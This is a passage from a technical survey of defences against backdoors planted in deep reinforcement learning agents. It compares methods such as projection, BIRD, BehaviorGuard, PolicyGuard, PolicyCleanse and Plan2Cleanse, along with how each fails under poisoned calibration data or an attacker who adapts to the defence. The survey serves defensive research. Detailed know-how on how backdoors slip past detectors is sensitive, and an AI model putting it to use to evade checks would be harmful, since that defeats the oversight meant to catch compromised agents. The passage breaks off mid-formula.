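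Kiourti and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that every known defence assumed discrete outputs, and that none had worked against a trigger that affects only some of the network's outputs. A related kind of backdoor works only in some of the states where the agent would otherwise choose a given action. A search for one patch that works on all the clean states would tend to reject this backdoor's trigger, because it fails on many of them.

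Opponent-action triggers present a different problem because, as Chen and colleagues observe, they depend on a pattern of interaction rather than on any single observation. The gradient search of Neural Cleanse also fails, because an opponent's move reaches the input only through the simulator's physics, and most simulators provide no gradient. Even with a gradient, the search would have to cover whole sequences of moves, which lasted from 5 to 100 steps in the BACKDOORL experiments.

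Activation Clustering might do better here than Neural Cleanse. After the trigger has passed, the network's memory must still carry some sign of it, which could make the activations differ clearly from those in normal play. But the defender would need recorded games that include the trigger, which a client who bought the policy doesn't have. Wang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, as did Liu and colleagues.

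### Old benchmarks and few defences

These experiments used small networks on standard benchmarks: Atari games, simulated two-player contests, and robot and driving logs. TrojDRL reports Neural Cleanse results for only two Breakout agents. The three studies did not test most of the defences described for image classifiers, including Fine-Pruning, ANP, NAD, FT-SAM and STRIP. The common claim that classifier defences fail on agents is therefore based mainly on results from Neural Cleanse, plain fine-tuning and two methods that sort the training data.

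Plain fine-tuning is also a weak defence for image classifiers. In Xu and colleagues' tests with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, it removed one of ten patch backdoors. The BAFFLE agents kept their backdoors after fine-tuning on twice that share, roughly what one would expect from a classifier under the same treatment. None of the three studies ran its defence on a classifier with matching settings, so they don't show how much of the failure is specific to reinforcement learning.

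Another weakness is that Gong and colleagues used default settings, keeping the original learning rate for fine-tuning. FT-SAM, which moves the weights further, might have given a different result, but would probably have reduced ordinary performance somewhat. However, a defender who didn't know the trigger would have no triggered episodes for checking tuned settings, so the defaults may be close to what a real defender would use.

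Among tests since 2025, the supply-chain study by Liu and colleagues supports the pessimistic reading. The TrojanTO study by Dai and colleagues is more encouraging, because fine-tuning on ten clean trajectories largely worked. The two studies used different types of trigger, kinds of network and training signals. Liu and colleagues' agent learned from the rewards of new games, whereas Dai and colleagues' model learned to predict recorded actions. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so the cause of the different outcomes is still unclear.

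## Using a trigger-free environment in place of clean samples

Plain fine-tuning on clean play leaves most backdoors in place. Defences designed for agents instead use clean play to learn what normal states or behaviour look like, or use the environment to search for a trigger and retrain the agent. All these methods require a trigger-free environment, which is easy to confuse with a clean dataset.

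The comparison table in *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen and colleagues) marks clean data as "Required" or "Not Required" for each defence. Of the five defences marked "Required", only Neural Cleanse originally used verified samples. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) filters the agent's observations using states recorded in a clean environment. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for the trigger and retrains the agent in such an environment. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) monitors the agent's neurons. Acharya and colleagues (2023) train a classifier on agents already labelled clean or backdoored. The table below repeats the clean-data column and adds what the defender must supply. It omits REStore, a defence for classifiers.

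| Defence | Clean data, as marked in *Plan2Cleanse* | What the defender supplies | Needs the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Required | Verified samples, or clean states if the model is an agent | Yes |
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | Required | Clean rollouts | No |
| BIRD | Required | A trigger-free environment, its reward and the agent's value network | Yes |
| Neuron monitoring (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis) | Required | Clean rollouts | Yes |
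| Classifier of agents (Acharya and colleagues) | Required | Many agents with trusted labels | Yes |
| PolicyCleanse and SHINE, which search for triggers by their effect on reward | Not required | An environment and its reward | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | Not required | A simulator and its reward | No |

A defender with a game emulator but no verified samples could use most of these defences, including several marked "Required". The "Not Required" entries are also open to dispute. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) describes a clean environment as a standard assumption of defences for agents and gives PolicyCleanse, SHINE and BIRD as examples.

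### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti and colleagues consider a user who downloads a policy and lacks the resources to train another. Their example is a driving policy that the user doesn't trust but can test for a few days in an enclosed facility. The defence leaves the policy unchanged and filters its observations.

The defender runs the policy for $n$ clean episodes and takes one state from each, written as a list of $D$ numbers. From these states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the defender computes

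$$\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j s_j^\top .$$

A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives $D$ perpendicular directions $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_D$, in order of how much the states vary along them, and the size of that variation, $\hat\lambda_i$. The first $d$ directions span the safe subspace. At deployment, the defender replaces each observation $s$ by its projection,

$$P_n s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat u_i\,(\hat u_i^\top s),$$

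which keeps the part of $s$ that lies along the safe directions and deletes the rest.

Bharti and colleagues tested a version of the game Boxing in which the agent reads 32 bytes of the console's memory. One byte is always zero in ordinary play, and the trigger sets it to 255. Clean states vary along about 24 directions, none of which involve the unused byte, so projecting a state onto those directions sets the byte back to zero. In Breakout, the trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top-left part of the arena, and projection erased it. With enough clean samples, both agents scored as well with the trigger as without it.

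The guarantee compares the defended policy under attack with the best possible policy in a clean environment. Let $P$ be the projection that the defender would compute from unlimited clean data, and let $f$ be the trigger, which the attacker adds to the state. The difference in value splits into three parts:

- The first is the loss from projecting clean states, since the deleted directions may contain something useful.
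- The second is the effect of the trigger on the projected policy. If $f$ lies entirely in the deleted directions, then $P(s+f) = Ps$, so this part is zero.
- The third is the error from estimating $P$ with $n$ samples.

Bharti and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-q$,

$$V^* - V_{\text{defended}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon ,$$

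provided that

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C\,d\,B^2L^2K^4\lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{g^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\left(D+\log\frac{2}{q}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the matrix that $\Sigma_n$ estimates, the $\lambda_i$ are its variations, and $g = \lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1}$ is the gap in variation between the last direction kept and the first one deleted. $L$ limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change between nearby states, and $B$ limits the average size of the states the agent observes under attack. $K$ describes how often clean states take extreme values, and $C$ is a constant.

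The guarantee shows how the need for clean play grows, but it gives little information about a particular agent. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible value is 100. The first term multiplies the square root of the deleted variation by $10{,}000\,L$, so it soon exceeds 100 unless the deleted directions contain almost no variation. For Breakout, $D$ is 28,224 (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels) and $d$ was about 20,000. If the defender accepts an error $\varepsilon$ of 10, the factors $d$, $D$ and $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ in the required number of samples alone multiply to about $6 \times 10^{14}$, whereas the experiments used at most 36,864 samples.

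The central assumption is that the trigger lies only in directions that ordinary play doesn't use. An unused memory byte fully satisfies this, but a patch on a part of the screen that the ball crosses would satisfy it only partly, so some of the patch would survive the projection. The theorem also assumes that the trigger changes what the agent sees but not the real state, so it doesn't cover opponent-action triggers.

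The defender has to choose $d$ without seeing the trigger. If $d$ is too small, projection deletes parts of the state that the agent needs, and if it is too large, the trigger may get through. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction whose $\hat\lambda_i$ was at least $10^{-10}$. A sample of $n$ states can yield at most $n$ directions, so a defender needs about 20,000 states to span the safe subspace they used for Breakout.

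Later studies disagree about how well this works. The table gives average Breakout scores from three of them, including *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | Projection, no trigger | Projection, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 298 | 8 | 142 | 140 |
| BehaviorGuard | 445 | 33 | 212 | 221 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 22.9 | 16.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

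In the first two studies, projection blocked the trigger, but the agent lost about half its ordinary score. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that projection distorts clean states. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the ordinary score fell very little. The amount of clean play does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues used 12,000 clean steps and Yu and colleagues used ten episodes of up to 2,000 steps, both probably too few to find 20,000 directions. The Breakout agents in *Plan2Cleanse* scored far lower to begin with, and the trigger hurt them less, so that test was also easier.

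### Restoring the trigger and retraining

Projection leaves the backdoor in the network, while BIRD tries to find the trigger and remove the backdoor. To use BIRD, the defender needs a trigger-free environment, the policy's weights and its value network.

The search uses a trace of the attack. An attacker who plants a backdoor by raising the reward in triggered states also teaches the value network to expect high returns there. The trigger should therefore be a small change to the state that makes the value network much more optimistic. BIRD looks for the perturbation $\Delta$ that solves

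$$\max_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\Delta)\,Q_\pi(s+\Delta,a)\Big] - \lambda_1\lVert\Delta\rVert_1 - \lambda_2 R(\Delta),$$

where $Q_\pi$ comes from the agent's value network and the states $s$ come from clean play. The second term penalises large perturbations. $R(\Delta)$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so the last term penalises scattered ones. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this search needs no target action, so it can look for untargeted backdoors as well.

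The search may find a perturbation that makes the value network's estimates wrong without changing what the agent does. Chen, Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by never computing gradients through the value network. They use it only to score perturbations, much as a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses reward to score actions.

The defender then runs the agent in the clean environment with and without $\Delta$ on every state. With $J(\pi)$ for the average return, $J_\Delta(\pi)$ for the average return with the perturbation, and $J_{\max}$ for the largest difference possible in that environment, the score is

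$$\phi = \frac{J_\Delta(\pi) - J(\pi)}{J_{\max}} .$$

The value network predicts a gain, so a large loss suggests that it learned from false rewards. In a clean agent, the same search should find a perturbation that helps or does little. BIRD reports a backdoor when $\phi \le -0.9$. If the largest possible difference were 300 points, an agent whose return fell from 298 to 8 would get $\phi = -0.97$ and be flagged. An agent whose return fell by half would not be flagged. A strict threshold avoids false alarms, but it misses a targeted backdoor whose target action is only slightly worse than the best one.

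Chen, Guo and colleagues tested detection on ten policies per task, five of them backdoored. The F1 score was 1.0 for a cooperative team game, 0.91 for Q\*bert and 0.67 for You Shall Not Pass, one of the contests with opponent-action triggers. Flagging all ten policies as backdoored would also score 0.67. Judging the same restored triggers by size, as Neural Cleanse does, gave scores of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.26 respectively.

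To repair the agent, the defender adds the restored trigger to the input, finds the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly, and resets them to zero. The agent then trains on the true reward with the restored trigger present part of the time. A constraint keeps its action probabilities on clean states close to those of the original policy. The table gives average scores or win rates over five backdoored policies per task. In the columns marked "trigger", the real trigger is present in every state.

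| Task | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Fine-tuned on clean play, trigger | BIRD, trigger | BIRD, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 11 | 269 | 320 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 1,741 |
| Q\*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,389 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| Sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 27.2% |

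In the three-action policy with a trigger feature $z$, a restored trigger makes $z$ non-zero, so training can reduce the trigger's weights. This is why BIRD can succeed where fine-tuning fails. The restored trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly if both activate many of the same neurons, which is also why BIRD resets neurons. With the trigger present, the win rate in the cooperative game was 90.7% with the reset and 6.7% without it. In You Shall Not Pass, it was 46.7% with the reset and 29.5% without it.

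BIRD relies on the value network, which comes from the same supplier as the policy. A supplier can withhold it or attach a harmless one, and Chen, Guo and colleagues treat both as harder cases than the one they mainly tested. The defender could train a new value network on clean rollouts, but these don't include the attacker's rewards, so the new network would contain no trace of them.

The same problem arises when the attacker leaves little or no trace in the value network. The weight-editing attack of Vyas and colleagues changes a finished policy without any false rewards, which may be part of the reason it defeated BIRD. Q-Incept uses false rewards but keeps them within the environment's natural limits. To compare defences across games, Yu and colleagues use a recovery rate: 0 means the defended agent does as badly with the trigger as the undefended one, and 1 means it does as well as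 the original agent without a trigger. BIRD's rate was 0.88 against ordinary attacks and 0.64 against an attack that, like Q-Incept, uses bounded rewards.

### Watching the agent's action probabilities

BehaviorGuard is a test-time defence that uses clean play to learn how the agent usually distributes its probabilities among actions. Let $p_{t,k}$ be the probability that the policy gives to action $k$ at step $t$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. For each action, the defence measures how far the probability lies from its clean average, in standard deviations:

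$$c_k = (p_{t,k}-\mu_k)\,/\,(\sigma_k+\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a single agent with $K$ actions, the behavioural drift score of the step is half the sum of the squares, $\tfrac12\,(c_1^2+\dots+c_K^2)$. Suppose three actions have average probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. A step with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a drift score of about 0.35. If a trigger changes them to 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, the score is about 15.8.

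Yu and colleagues calculate the score on clean runs and set the alarm threshold $\tau_D$ at its 95th percentile, so 5% of clean steps exceed it. Because one high score is weak evidence, the defence acts only after five in a row. If the scores were independent, five clean steps in a row would all exceed the threshold with probability $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. Scores on neighbouring steps are probably correlated, so false alarms would be more common than this.

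A second test covers a whole run. Yu and colleagues take the average drift score and the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean play, rescale both using clean runs, and add them. They report a backdoor if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs.

Once BehaviorGuard raises an alarm, it replaces each suspect action with probability 0.5. The replacement is the most common clean action at that time step, which the defence looks up in a list without considering the state. This can be useful if every game unfolds in much the same way, as an Atari game can when the experimenter adds no randomness. It would work poorly for driving, because traffic at a given time step differs from one journey to the next.

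The defended agents recovered almost completely. In Seaquest, a backdoored agent scored 1,663 without the trigger, 141 with it, and 1,656 with both the trigger and BehaviorGuard. In Breakout, the figures were 445, 33 and 518. Without a trigger, the defence did not reduce any Atari score. Against attacks that kept rewards within bounds, its recovery rate was 1.09, compared with 0.64 for BIRD and 0.72 for SHINE.

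The drift score does not depend on whether an action suits the state. Suppose a clean agent has three actions, is always certain which to take, and takes each a third of the time. Every clean step has a drift score of 1.5. A trigger that makes the agent stay still with complete certainty also gives a score of 1.5, so the threshold cannot separate triggered steps from clean ones. BehaviorGuard only works if the agent is usually less certain without the trigger than with it, or uncertain in a different way.

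If the baseline comes from the suspect policy's own clean runs, the defence can detect a change when the trigger appears. Yu and colleagues also claim that backdoored policies differ from clean ones even without a trigger. To test for that difference, the defender would need a clean policy for the same task, and a defender who had one might not need the suspect policy.

The difference between clean and backdoored policies also depends on the setting. Backdoored policies had more widely spread drift scores than clean ones in Breakout, but more concentrated scores in the sumo contest. Yu and colleagues therefore added a measure of how abruptly the density of the scores changes over time. This raised the area under the curve for detection in the three contests from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered run gets a higher score than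 a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift for future work.

### Measuring distance from normal play

PolicyGuard scores how unfamiliar each step is, using only the agent's states and actions. The defender records up to 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process to them. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity at a new point from the values at similar points in its training data. It also gives a variance, which is small near the training points and large far from them. In PolicyGuard, the Gaussian process predicts the episode's final reward, but the defence uses only the variance.

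A recurrent network first compresses the history up to step $t$ into a vector $h_t$. The Gaussian process compares this vector with a set of reference points $Z$ learned from clean play. If $x_t$ is the current state-action pair, the score is

$$U(x_t) = K_{x_t x_t} - K_{x_t Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z x_t} + K_{x_t Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,S\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z x_t}.$$

Each entry of a matrix $K$ measures the similarity between two points, from 1 for identical points to near 0 for distant ones. $S$ describes the uncertainty at the reference points. With a single reference point and the last term left out, a step's variance is about 0.04 at distance 0.2 and about 0.98 at distance 2, where distance is in units of the similarity function's width.

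The Gaussian process needs a complete episode, but a monitor has to decide at step $t$, before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore attach the endings of recorded clean episodes to the history so far. They calculate the variance at step $t$ for each of these artificial episodes and average the middle half of the results. Detection was best with 64 or more recorded endings.

The average area under the curve for single steps was 0.856 across three Atari games with patch triggers and 0.859 across four contests with opponent-action triggers. STRIP did better on the patches, with 0.900, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. Guo and Huang tested only the first four steps after each trigger, because an alarm in that window would leave time to intervene. Their agents needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in Atari and ten in the contests.

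Hard-coded backdoors use an explicit rule to switch from a clean policy to a failing one. A user could spot the rule in the code, but a customer with only a query interface could not. Against these backdoors, a black-box version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.500 and PolicyCleanse 0.503, no better than guessing. PolicyGuard scored 0.868 when the trigger was a patch and 0.878 when it was an opponent's move. SHINE scored 0.826 and 0.810 on the same two trigger types, so hard-coding does not defeat every method that searches for triggers.

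Guo and Huang used equal numbers of clean and triggered steps, but real triggers are rare. Against Q-Incept in Pong, PolicyGuard flagged 75% of triggered steps and 10% of clean ones. In an episode with 2,000 clean steps and 20 triggered ones, it would raise about 200 false alarms and 15 correct ones. PolicyGuard cannot correct an action, and Guo and Huang suggest taking a safe default action after an alarm. With a 10% false alarm rate, the agent would do this on a tenth of its clean steps. Requiring several alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, might help.

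The paper also proves that triggered steps have higher expected variance than clean ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points than clean steps do. This assumption is most of what a defender would want to establish, so the evidence for PolicyGuard comes mainly from the experiments.

Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows the defence. They altered the planted actions to match the variance of normal play, then used them to train a backdoor in two contests. At the usual poisoning rate of 20%, the agent did not learn the backdoor. Above 40% it did, but it played worse without the trigger and the variance rose again. These results are encouraging, but they cover one evasion strategy and no patch triggers.

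### Neurons, labelled agents and predicted states

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis look for unusual patterns in the activations of the policy's neurons while the agent runs. They designed the method for in-distribution triggers, which are conditions the environment could produce by itself but almost never does. Unlike an unusual pixel pattern, which would stand out in the observation, such a trigger might show only in how the network responds to it. The defender needs access to the neurons, and also needs clean rollouts to learn which patterns are normal. The method detects triggers but does not correct the agent's actions.

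Acharya and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that an agent has a backdoor. Its training data are features of how agents respond to observations, taken from a collection of agents labelled as clean or backdoored. The defender has to trust those labels and hope that a new agent's backdoor resembles the ones in the collection. An attacker with a new kind of trigger could probably evade the classifier, and a new task may need a new collection.

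In 2023, Hao Chen and colleagues proposed Recovery Triggered States, which trains a second network to predict the next state from earlier states and actions. The agent then acts on the prediction instead of the observation, which might contain a trigger. The defender has to trust the records used to train the predictor. A prediction made from the last real observation may carry over a trigger already in it, while a long chain of predictions accumulates errors.

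### When the environment contains the trigger

An attacker may have tampered with the environment that the defender believes is clean. The harm depends on how the defence uses rollouts from that environment.

Projection can fail if even one of the sampled states contains the trigger. Suppose the defender of the Boxing agent collects 40 states, and one has the trigger value of 255 in the unused byte. The corresponding entry of $\Sigma_n$ is then $255^2/40$, or about 1,600, far above the cut-off of $10^{-10}$. The safe subspace will therefore include that byte, and the filter will let the trigger through. If the defender of a Breakout agent sampled 32,768 states from an environment poisoned at TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, about eight would contain the trigger. A higher cut-off might exclude the trigger, but would also delete more of the ordinary state.

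A percentile threshold is much more tolerant of triggered steps in the calibration data. At a rate of 0.025%, they barely move the 95th percentile of the drift score, so BehaviorGuard would still raise the alarm. It would fail if they made up more than about 5% of the data, because the threshold would fall among their scores. PolicyGuard's tolerance is in between. Its 20,000 episodes could contain about 1,000 triggered steps at TrojDRL's rate, and the Gaussian process might learn to treat them as familiar.

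In-distribution triggers cause a similar problem, because they can put backdoor behaviour in the reference data even if nobody has tampered with the environment. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) introduced a simple way to plant them, and hypothesised that they are harder to detect. Suppose the trigger condition arises by chance once in 100,000 steps. A defender who records 12,000 steps has an 11% chance of including it, but one who records four million steps will include it about 40 times. The agent may fail each time, but 40 losses in 20,000 episodes could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

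### When deployment differs from the test

Clean rollouts cover only the conditions in which the defender recorded them. In the enclosed driving facility, the car might never meet a cyclist or heavy rain. Projection removes whatever the test drives did not contain, so it could blur a cyclist for the same reason it erases a sticker. This mistake is more dangerous than a false alarm because nobody would notice it until the car reacted badly.

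Monitors raise more false alarms when conditions change. For example, 30% of ordinary steps might exceed BehaviorGuard's threshold instead of the expected 5%. If scores were independent, the chance of five in a row, which triggers an intervention, would rise from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 400. An episode of 2,000 steps would then have about five false interventions, each replacing some of the agent's actions with ones recorded under the old conditions.

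Yu and colleagues say that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration. The defender would then need clean rollouts from the new conditions, but may have no trigger-free environment that reproduces those conditions. Guo and Huang raise the same concern about robots, whose sensors are noisy and whose surroundings change. They tested PolicyGuard only in simulators, and its detection became much worse when they added random noise with a magnitude above 0.2 to the states.

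### When there is no environment

A game emulator can quickly generate the amount of clean play these defences used, but a physical robot would sometimes need a long time to collect it. The table converts each amount to time on a robot that records 20 steps per second, excluding time for resets and repairs.

| Defence | Clean play in tests on games | Time on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, as run by Chen and colleagues | 12,000 steps | 10 minutes |
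| BIRD, as run by Chen and colleagues | 30,000 to 50,000 steps | 25 to 42 minutes |
| BehaviorGuard | Up to 2 million steps | Up to 28 hours |
| PolicyGuard | Up to 4 million steps | Up to 56 hours |

BIRD's short time is misleading, because the robot would spend some of it acting on restored triggers that make it fail. PolicyGuard only requires observations of the robot doing its normal job, but collecting them still means running a suspect policy on real equipment for more than two days.

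A developer who cannot run the agent can get normal states only from the log. The developer can show the logged states to the policy and record its action probabilities. Yu and colleagues suggest historical logs as a possible source of BehaviorGuard's baseline. But if an attacker had poisoned 10% of the log, as in BAFFLE, and the triggered states had the highest drift scores, the 95th-percentile threshold would fall in the middle of those scores. About half the triggered steps would then count as normal, and if the scores were independent, only 3% of runs of five triggered steps would raise the alarm.

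Projection has a different problem with BAFFLE, whose robot trigger consists of three velocity readings that vary constantly in ordinary running. None of the 17 readings in the Half-Cheetah log is idle like the unused byte in Boxing. Projection would therefore either keep the trigger or delete information that the robot needs to run. Dai and colleagues saw the second outcome in their TrojanTO tests.

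BIRD has to run the agent to measure how much return it loses when a restored trigger is present. Running the agent in a model of the environment fitted to the log would still rely on the poisoned records.

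## Searching for triggers with reward as the test

Clean play shows a defender how an agent normally behaves, but it never contains the trigger. A defender who can run the agent can also try to set off the backdoor and watch for a collapse in the agent's return. Reward replaces the labels used to test a classifier, because it shows that the agent responded badly even if nobody knows the right response.

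For an opponent-action trigger, the defender looks for the moves $a_1,\dots,a_T$ that solve

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-r_t)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward. The suspect policy stays frozen throughout, so from the opponent's side it is simply part of the environment. Finding the trigger becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed.

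### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, solve this problem by training a probing opponent against the suspect agent, in the two-player contests that Wang and colleagues used for BACKDOORL. The defender has to run the suspect agent in its environment and see its rewards, but the search needs neither the agent's weights nor its value network. One round works as follows:

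1. The probing opponent makes 10 moves against a humanoid agent, or 40 against a four-legged one. For each move it receives the negative of the suspect agent's reward.
2. It then stands still for 50 steps while the suspect agent plays on.
3. If the suspect agent collapses in those 50 steps, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise it gets a penalty of 1,000.
4. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates the opponent, and the next round begins.

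The wait matters because a triggered agent doesn't fail at once. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, the rewards of failing and healthy agents clearly differed only after about 40 steps.

A humanoid agent has collapsed if it falls over. For four-legged agents the test uses the return. Let $R$ be the negative of the agent's total reward over the 50 steps. The defender first records $R$ in 500 runs against an opponent that does nothing, and then flags a sequence of moves if

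$$R \ge \text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}.$$

This is the outlier test from Neural Cleanse with a cut-off of 4 instead of 2. If the agent normally earns 100 in 50 steps and the median absolute deviation is 5, the test flags nothing until the return falls to about 70. The test can miss a trigger that also appears in the reference runs, which define normal play. In BACKDOORL's original experiments the trigger was an opponent that stood still, so an agent with that trigger would already be failing in those runs. Guo and colleagues planted random sequences of moves instead, and their test did not face this problem.

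Each search runs under one fixed set of starting conditions, because the starting state can affect whether the backdoor fires. The defender repeats the search under many other sets of conditions and reports a backdoor if any search finds a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each contest. After 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of searches had found a trigger in the backdoored four-legged agents and at least 36.6% in the backdoored humanoid agents. No search found a trigger in a benign agent, and with repeated searches the defence classified every agent correctly.

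Guo and colleagues also report that three sets of starting conditions were enough to detect every backdoor, but three probably aren't enough in the hardest cases. If each search succeeds 11.6% of the time, three independent searches have only a 31% chance of finding a trigger, and the defender needs about 25 searches for a 95% chance. A search of 2,500 iterations took around six hours on one graphics card.

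To repair the agent, PolicyCleanse uses the reward to find correct actions for the games in which the agent failed. It returns the agent to each state in a failed game, tries other actions, and replaces the recorded action with the one that leads to the highest return. The agent then learns by imitation from the corrected games mixed with normal ones, of which Guo and colleagues used 10,000 for the four-legged race and 100,000 for the other contests. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often against the trigger than agents fine-tuned only on clean play. The repair took almost two hours per agent and, unlike the search, requires access to the agent's weights.

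### Searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse, the 2026 method of Chen and colleagues, drops the probing opponent and searches over moves directly. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Here a branch is a move by the opponent, and a promising branch is one that hurts the suspect agent. After trying a move in the simulator, the search updates its score with

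$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow -r_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

Taking the maximum score suits the task. Suppose a move has ten possible continuations, of which nine are harmless and score 0 and one makes the agent collapse and scores 100. The average is 10, which might look like noise, but the maximum is 100, so the search returns to that branch.

A humanoid opponent sets 17 numbers at every step, so the search cannot list all its moves. With a fixed probability, the search draws a new move from anywhere in the range. Otherwise it draws one from the region closer to the best move so far than to any other move it has tried. As the tree grows, these regions shrink and the search concentrates on the harmful part of the range.

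The search then replays its candidates and keeps those that reliably set off the failure, to rule out sequences that passed by luck. If a healthy agent's returns followed a normal distribution, a sequence would pass the four-legged agents' threshold by chance about once in 32,000 tries. A search of 1,000 episodes would have a 3% chance of a false alarm, and 500 such searches would produce about 16 false alarms.

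Chen and colleagues ran 500 searches per method, with up to 1,000 episodes each, on ten backdoored policies per environment. The environments were two races and a simulated wireless network in which the agent assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power. In the network, the attacker controls one phone and sends the trigger as a pattern of signal measurements. The table gives the share of searches that found a trigger.

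| Test | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid bodies | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Wireless, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The gain of 61.4 percentage points that Chen and colleagues highlight comes only from the last row. Where the trigger almost always works, PolicyCleanse did slightly better. In the four-legged race, random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse, which suggests that these backdoors were easy to set off.

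The practical difference may also be smaller than it looks in the table, because a defender can run several searches. Four independent PolicyCleanse searches at 60.9% would find a trigger 98% of the time. With the rare wireless trigger, twenty would reach about 92%, unless the low average comes partly from policies on which PolicyCleanse always fails. Plan2Cleanse's clearest advantage is therefore speed. On average, it found triggers in 46 simulated steps for the humanoid and 384 for the four-legged agent, while PolicyCleanse took 765 and 1,296.

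### Replanning while the agent runs

Plan2Cleanse counters backdoors at run time, without changing the policy's weights. It checks whether the opponent's current move lies in a region that the search marked as dangerous. If so, it simulates several hundred short futures that start with slightly altered versions of the agent's intended action, and the agent takes the action with the best simulated return. The candidates always include the original action, so the agent departs from it only if the simulator predicts a better result.

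In the humanoid race, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of its games under the trigger. It won 39.7% with PolicyCleanse's repair and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse's replanning. A benign agent won 47.0%, so replanning must have done more than cancel the backdoor, since searching a simulator for better moves helps any player. The comparison did not include a benign agent with replanning, so it is unclear how much of the 18.6-point gain came from removing the backdoor. PolicyCleanse did better in the four-legged race, winning 40.3% of games compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse. In the wireless network, replanning restored the average data rate to at least 11.5 GB/s, while a benign controller reached 12.1 GB/s.

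Each replanned action in the races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need a simulator that runs 40,000 steps a second whenever an opponent's move looks suspicious. The wireless task needs only about 50 steps per decision, and Chen and colleagues measured a delay of 26 milliseconds, within the 10 milliseconds to one second that such controllers allow.

For patch triggers, Plan2Cleanse uses a search that doesn't involve reward. It divides an Atari screen into 49 squares, paints over each in turn and checks whether the agent's action changes. If painting over exactly one square changes the action, that square gets a vote, and the square with the most votes marks the suspected location. In tests with four patch shapes, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the right place. In Pong, replanning at the marked location raised the backdoored agent's score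 from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 is a win every time. But the search would find nothing in a trigger-free environment, because it can only paint over a patch that is already on the screen. Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 frames with the trigger on a tenth of them.

### Learning from the attacker's successes

In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) accept that limitation and build a defence around it. They assume the attacker and the defender share a single environment, the operating environment, where the trigger appears occasionally, at times the defender doesn't know. The defender observes the agent's failures and works out what caused them.

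SHINE first records a few hundred episodes with the total reward of each, and fits a model that predicts the total from the individual steps. The model gives every step a weight, and the steps with the highest weights in failed episodes are the likeliest to contain the trigger. SHINE then looks for the part of the observation that drove the agent's action at those steps. It multiplies each state by a mask,

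$$\tilde s = s \circ m, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta_j),$$

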